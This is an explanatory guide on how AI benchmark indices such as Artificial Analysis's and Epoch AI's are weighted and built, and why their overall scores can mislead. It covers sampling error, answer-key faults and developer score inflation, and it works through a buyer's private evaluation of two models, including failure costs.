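| Science | 90 | 75 | 0% |
| Long documents | 60 | 78 | 60% |
| Tool use | 65 | 77 | 30% |
| **Average with equal weights** | **80** | **78** | |
| **Average with the firm's weights** | **64.5** | **77.9** | |

A weighted average multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. With the firm's weights, A gets 0.1 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 65 = 64.5. A leads by 2 points on a leaderboard with equal weights but trails by more than 13 with the firm's weights. Equal weights suit only someone who does as much mathematics as document reading, even though they look neutral.

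A scores 10 points higher than B on coding and 18 points lower on long documents. For a job made up of only these two tasks, B is the better choice once long documents make up more than 10 ÷ (10 + 18), or about 36%, of the work.

Real models differ in this way too. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, announced that Claude Fable 5.1 led its overall index. In the same announcement, it reported that Fable 5.1 passed 26.2% of the tasks in GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, while GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2%.

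The difference can be much larger on a specialised job. *StoreBench* (2026) has AI agents run a shop. The table shows its results beside Artificial Analysis's overall scores from June 2026 (July for GPT-5.6 Sol).

| Model | Overall index | Running a shop (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 0.538 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | 0.668 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 0.700 |

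DeepSeek's model has by far the lowest overall score of the four but the best result on StoreBench, the shopkeeping test. Settings and wrappers may differ between the two tests, and this could explain part of the mismatch. StoreBench's top four models keep the same order whether its score gives more weight to business results or to reliability, so the weighting is not the cause.

*BenchScope* (2026) compared the results of 4,576 models on six tests and found that the choice of tests in an average can matter more than their weights. The best set of four tests put about 97% of model pairs in the same order as all six did, and the worst set about 88%. The model with the highest average ranked 441st on the mathematics test. Two of the six tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, carried much the same information, so the average in effect counted it twice.

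Close overall scores can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of open models whose overall accuracy was within 5 points of each other. The median gap was 1.2 points overall, but the models typically differed by 4.7 points on individual subjects. In 29.5% of all pairs, the model that scored higher in science scored lower in the art and sports category.

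### How two current indices are built

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests in four equal categories.

| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (office projects) 15%, AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business apps) 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
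| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (physics) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge and avoiding false answers) 15%, HLE-Diamond (hard reasoning and knowledge questions) 10% |

Artificial Analysis runs the tests for its index itself, under the same conditions for every model. It considers the index more useful than any other single measure, but warns that it may not apply directly to every use. An overall score can combine very different results in different fields. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka calculated that Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall, scored 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science.

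The index had nine versions in 2026. By November, six of the ten tests in January's version had gone and the other four had been revised. Most of these changes had good reasons, such as replacing a test that the best models had mastered, but they also changed how much each skill counts towards the score. In October, Artificial Analysis dropped one test of long documents and halved the weight of another, which cut their combined share from 15% to 5%. That made the index less relevant to the document-heavy firm. Changing the graders can also affect scores. When Artificial Analysis upgraded its grader models and repaired one test in August, most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7.

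Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for six professions, which reuse most of the same tests with different weights. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the legal index gives 30% to legal knowledge, 10% to long documents and nothing to coding. A law firm that mainly reviews contracts could choose its own weights for these components.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no fixed weights. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

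**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. The same gain takes about 35 points on WeirdML, an unusual machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08.

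Epoch AI estimates all these values together and reports each model's capability with a 90% interval. It sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Models don't need to have taken the same tests, so the index can compare systems released years apart, which a plain average can't do. Artificial Analysis uses a similar method for a separate index of progress over time.

Even with a statistical fit, the overall score depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI chooses to include, and a benchmark with a steep slope and little noise influences it more than a shallow, noisy one. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59, with developers' own figures for 14 of them. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across effort settings and providers. This suits a study of what models can do at their best, but a customer who uses the cheapest setting will get worse performance.

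### What one inflated score does to an index

In a weighted average, gaming one component moves the total by

**weight × inflation of that component**

If a developer gains 20 points on a test with a 15% weight by training on similar tasks, its model's index score rises by 3 points. In July 2026, the top three developers' best models scored 60, 59 and 57 on the Intelligence Index. A 3-point gain would have tied the third model with the first, although it would have come from one test and might have been useless to most customers.

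Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private test material to 40% in September 2026 to limit gaming. This makes leaks less likely, but private tests do little to counter practice on similar tasks.

For the Epoch index, the effect depends on the slope. Turning the formula around gives the capability that a single score implies:

**C = D + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α**

Inflating an ARC-AGI score from 50% to 60% raises the model's implied capability by 1.9 points, and the same inflation on WeirdML raises it by 5.1. The index rises by less because it also depends on the model's other scores. One inflated score therefore has fairly little effect on the index for a model with many scores, but Epoch AI accepts models with as few as four.

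### How much a general score predicts

Overall scores have some use because models' strengths are strongly related. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the fewest underlying dimensions that could explain models' benchmark scores. One dimension, on which every major benchmark counted positively, explained about half of the variation. The only other candidate was borderline significant. Models ranked high on it if they were strong at agent tasks relative to vision and advanced mathematics, and Claude models took the top five places.

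The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that one model led all six profession indexes at their launch. This also points to a general factor, though less strongly than it seems to, because in the current versions AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience together make up 45–70% of each index. A model that does well on those two therefore has an advantage in every profession.

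Researchers disagree about how many abilities lie behind the scores. According to *ADELE technical blog*, one study found three factors, another found one, and Epoch AI found two. The blog attributes this to changes in the models tested and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task. The general factor may exist because one underlying ability improves performance on everything, or because developers work on every popular skill at once. If the second explanation is right, a general score will predict less about a job that no developer has trained for.

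For a specialised user, the part that a general score leaves unexplained is large. With a correlation of about 0.7 between two benchmarks, two models picked at random will be in the same order on both about three times in four. Knowing the score on one benchmark narrows the uncertainty about the other to

**√(1 − 0.7²) = 71% of the original spread**

If models' scores on a specialised task have a standard deviation of 10 points, the spread among models with the same score on another benchmark would be about 7 points. A broad index should predict the task better than a single benchmark does. Epoch AI's index has a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, which would reduce the spread to 4.4 points, but the index is built from those benchmarks and not from a user's own tasks.

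Moreover, these correlations come from models of very different ages and sizes. As Epoch AI points out, models separated by years differ on almost any task. A buyer usually chooses among a few recent ones. If the general scores on the shortlist vary by a fraction u of the spread in the full set, a correlation of r falls to roughly

**r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)**

With r = 0.7 and u = 0.3, this is only 0.28. A general index is therefore useful for ruling out weak models, but much less so for choosing between the last two or three candidates.

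### Passing the test and doing the job

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about half presented no evidence of construct validity. Questions taken from a convenient source may leave out part of the skill being tested. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

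A benchmark's label is also a weak guide to what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two reasoning tests often ranked the models no more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did, which we wouldn't expect if "reasoning" and "knowledge" were separate abilities. In a subset of the benchmarks, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

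For example, many developers report BBQ scores as a measure of social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests.

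Desai and colleagues also found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. If one score averages how well a model handles both kinds of request, a model that answers too many harmful requests could score the same as one that refuses too many harmless ones, though they would cause a customer opposite problems.

The best measurement of the gap between a test and the job comes from software. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review patches for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The AI patches included 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and did not tell the reviewers who had written each patch.

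The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If they would accept a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the automatic ones, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Many of the rejected patches had poor code quality, while others broke something else or didn't fix the problem.

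Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise the patch after the first review, so the result doesn't mean that half of the agents' work was useless. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. METR suspects that a similar gap exists on other benchmarks of professional work.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to measure the job more closely by grading whether a maintainer would accept a model's code change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. A patch that fails any blocking requirement gets zero. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

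Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and ranks its own model, SWE-2, alongside its competitors' models. SWE-2 fell from third of eight in the benchmark's previous edition to sixth in this one, which is evidence against crude favouritism, but Cognition still chose the tasks and approved the criteria. Artificial Analysis gives the benchmark a 15% weight in its index and does its own runs, which removes doubts about how the models were run but not about how the benchmark was designed.

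Tests of office work also have gaps. In AA-Briefcase, an agent receives the files of a multi-week business project and produces documents a client might pay for. The agent can't ask the client questions, and language models grade its work. GDP.pdf grades more as a strict client would, because a task counts only if the answer meets every criterion. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one 92% of the time would pass only about 35% of the tasks, assuming its errors were independent. Whether such a model is still useful for a job depends on how much harm a missed detail would do.

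### What a small lead means

A benchmark contains a sample of all the tasks it could have contained. If a model's true success rate is p and the benchmark has n independent items, the standard error of its score is

**√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

| True success rate | Standard error, 100 items | Standard error, 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 80% | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
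| 95% | 2.2 points | 1.0 point |

A score of 80% on 100 items has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so it is compatible with a true rate between roughly 72% and 88%. The margin is wider for the difference between two models' scores, because both are uncertain. If each model scored about 80% on its own set of 500 items, a gap of less than 5 points could easily be due to chance. The margin is smaller when both models answer the same items, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

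In the example of models A and B, suppose each of the five tests had 100 items. A's 2-point overall lead, which determines the leaderboard ranking, would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it could easily be luck. B's 18-point lead on long documents would have a standard error of 6.4 points, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

Several parts of the Intelligence Index are small. CritPt v2 has 40 problems in the index, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks and Terminal-Bench-Science has 70. Running each task three times reduces the error from a model's inconsistency, but not the error from testing so few tasks. If every component were a pass-or-fail test with a 50% success rate, which gives the largest error, the whole index would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that a model is better, even at the index's own mix of tasks.

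Errors in the test items add to this problem, and a larger test doesn't remove them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a major correction on 12 June 2026 to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the 350 problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

If a share e of the items is faulty and no model can get credit for them, a model with true ability a scores

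**a × (1 − e)**

With 42% of the items faulty, a model that could solve 70% of sound problems would score about 41%. A rival that could solve 60% would score about 35%, so a true lead of 10 points would appear as 6. Both models would lose the same proportion of their score, so their order would stay the same. Consistent with this, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose after the correction while the rankings remained broadly intact.

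Near the top of the scale, matching mistakes in the answer key can change how models rank. If 1% of the key to a 500-item test is wrong, those 5 items could account for a lead of 1 percentage point.

The gap between two models' scores also depends on how hard the test is. Claude Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and by 19 on FrontierCode 2.0, though neither model had changed. In an index that gives FrontierCode a 15% weight, switching editions would increase its contribution to the overall gap from about 1 point to about 3.

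### Testing models on one's own workload

A buyer can avoid many of these problems with a private test of real tasks drawn at random from recent work. Each kind of task then appears in roughly the proportion in which it occurs, so a plain average of the scores gives it the right weight. Choosing tasks by hand can skew the test, because people tend to pick interesting examples and dull tasks may be most of the job. Rare but high-stakes tasks need extra examples, which the buyer can give less weight in the average.

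A buyer should keep the tasks private, because a published test can end up in training data, as GPQA's rephrased questions did. The model's provider will still receive every prompt, so the buyer can choose terms that forbid training on the prompts, and should never send the answers.

Each model should run with the prompt, tools, effort level and spending limit that the buyer will use. If the models need different prompts, the buyer should spend about the same effort on each prompt and tune the prompts on tasks outside the test. All models should then do the same tasks.

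METR's study is a good example of how to grade the work. The people who normally approve the work should grade it without knowing which model produced it, after names and other identifying details have been removed. Including some finished human work shows how strict the graders are. If they reject a third of the work the firm has already delivered to clients, a model's 60% approval rate is only slightly below the human rate.

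The record should include cost, time and serious failures as well as passes. Models of similar quality can differ widely in price. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.5 a score of 54 at $0.31 per task, while GPT-5.5, which had scored 55 in June, cost $0.99. Serious failures need a separate count. AutomationBench-AA gives zero to any task in which the model breaks a safety rule, so sending a client's file to a stranger scores the same as leaving the task undone.

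The guide *Why the Leaderboard Lies* suggests ten tasks for specialised work. That is enough to expose a hopeless model or a broken wrapper, but too few to choose between models of similar ability. Suppose one model's true success rate is 80% and another's is 70%. On ten tasks, with independent results, the better model would come out ahead only 60% of the time, tie 18% of the time and lose 22% of the time.

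Buyers should repeat the test whenever they change the prompt or wrapper, the provider updates the model, or a strong new model appears. Leads are short: GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year, but Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead lasted little more than three months. Keeping some old tasks lets buyers compare results over time, and adding new ones keeps the test current as the work changes.

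### A comparison worked through

Suppose the document-heavy firm tests models A and B on 300 of its own tasks: 30 in coding, 180 with long documents and 90 with tools. It sets the number of tasks in advance so that nobody can stop the test when the model they prefer is ahead.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both models passed | 180 |
| Only A passed | 24 |
| Only B passed | 48 |
| Neither passed | 48 |

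A passed 204 tasks, or 68%, and B passed 228, or 76%. The gap is 8 points, smaller than the 13 that the public scores suggested. Only the 72 tasks on which the models differed say anything about which is better. With b tasks that only B passed, a tasks that only A passed and n tasks in all, the standard error of the gap is

**√(a + b − (b − a)² ÷ n) ÷ n**

This gives a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% interval for B's lead of 2.5 to 13.5 points. With 100 tasks in the same proportions, the interval would have run from −1.5 to 17.5 points, and the firm could not have ruled out that A was better.

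Model B seems better for this work, but the firm also looked at the failures. An ordinary failure costs $12 in staff time. A serious one, such as a wrong deadline in a letter to a client, costs about $500.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per task | $0.40 | $0.90 |
| Ordinary failures | 93 | 63 |
| Serious failures | 3 | 9 |
| Total cost per task, including failures | $9.12 | $18.42 |

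For A, the total is 0.40 + (93 × 12 + 3 × 500) ÷ 300. By this measure, A costs half as much as B, although it fails more often.

That result depends on 12 serious failures. If both models were equally prone to them and never failed seriously on the same task, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 9 would still occur about 15% of the time. If each had six, B would be cheaper, at $13.54 against $14.00. Before choosing, the firm could run both models on more tasks of the kind that caused the serious failures.

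It could also pay someone $3 per task to check the answers. If the checker caught every serious error and turned it into an ordinary failure, the total would fall to $7.24 per task for A and $6.78 for B.
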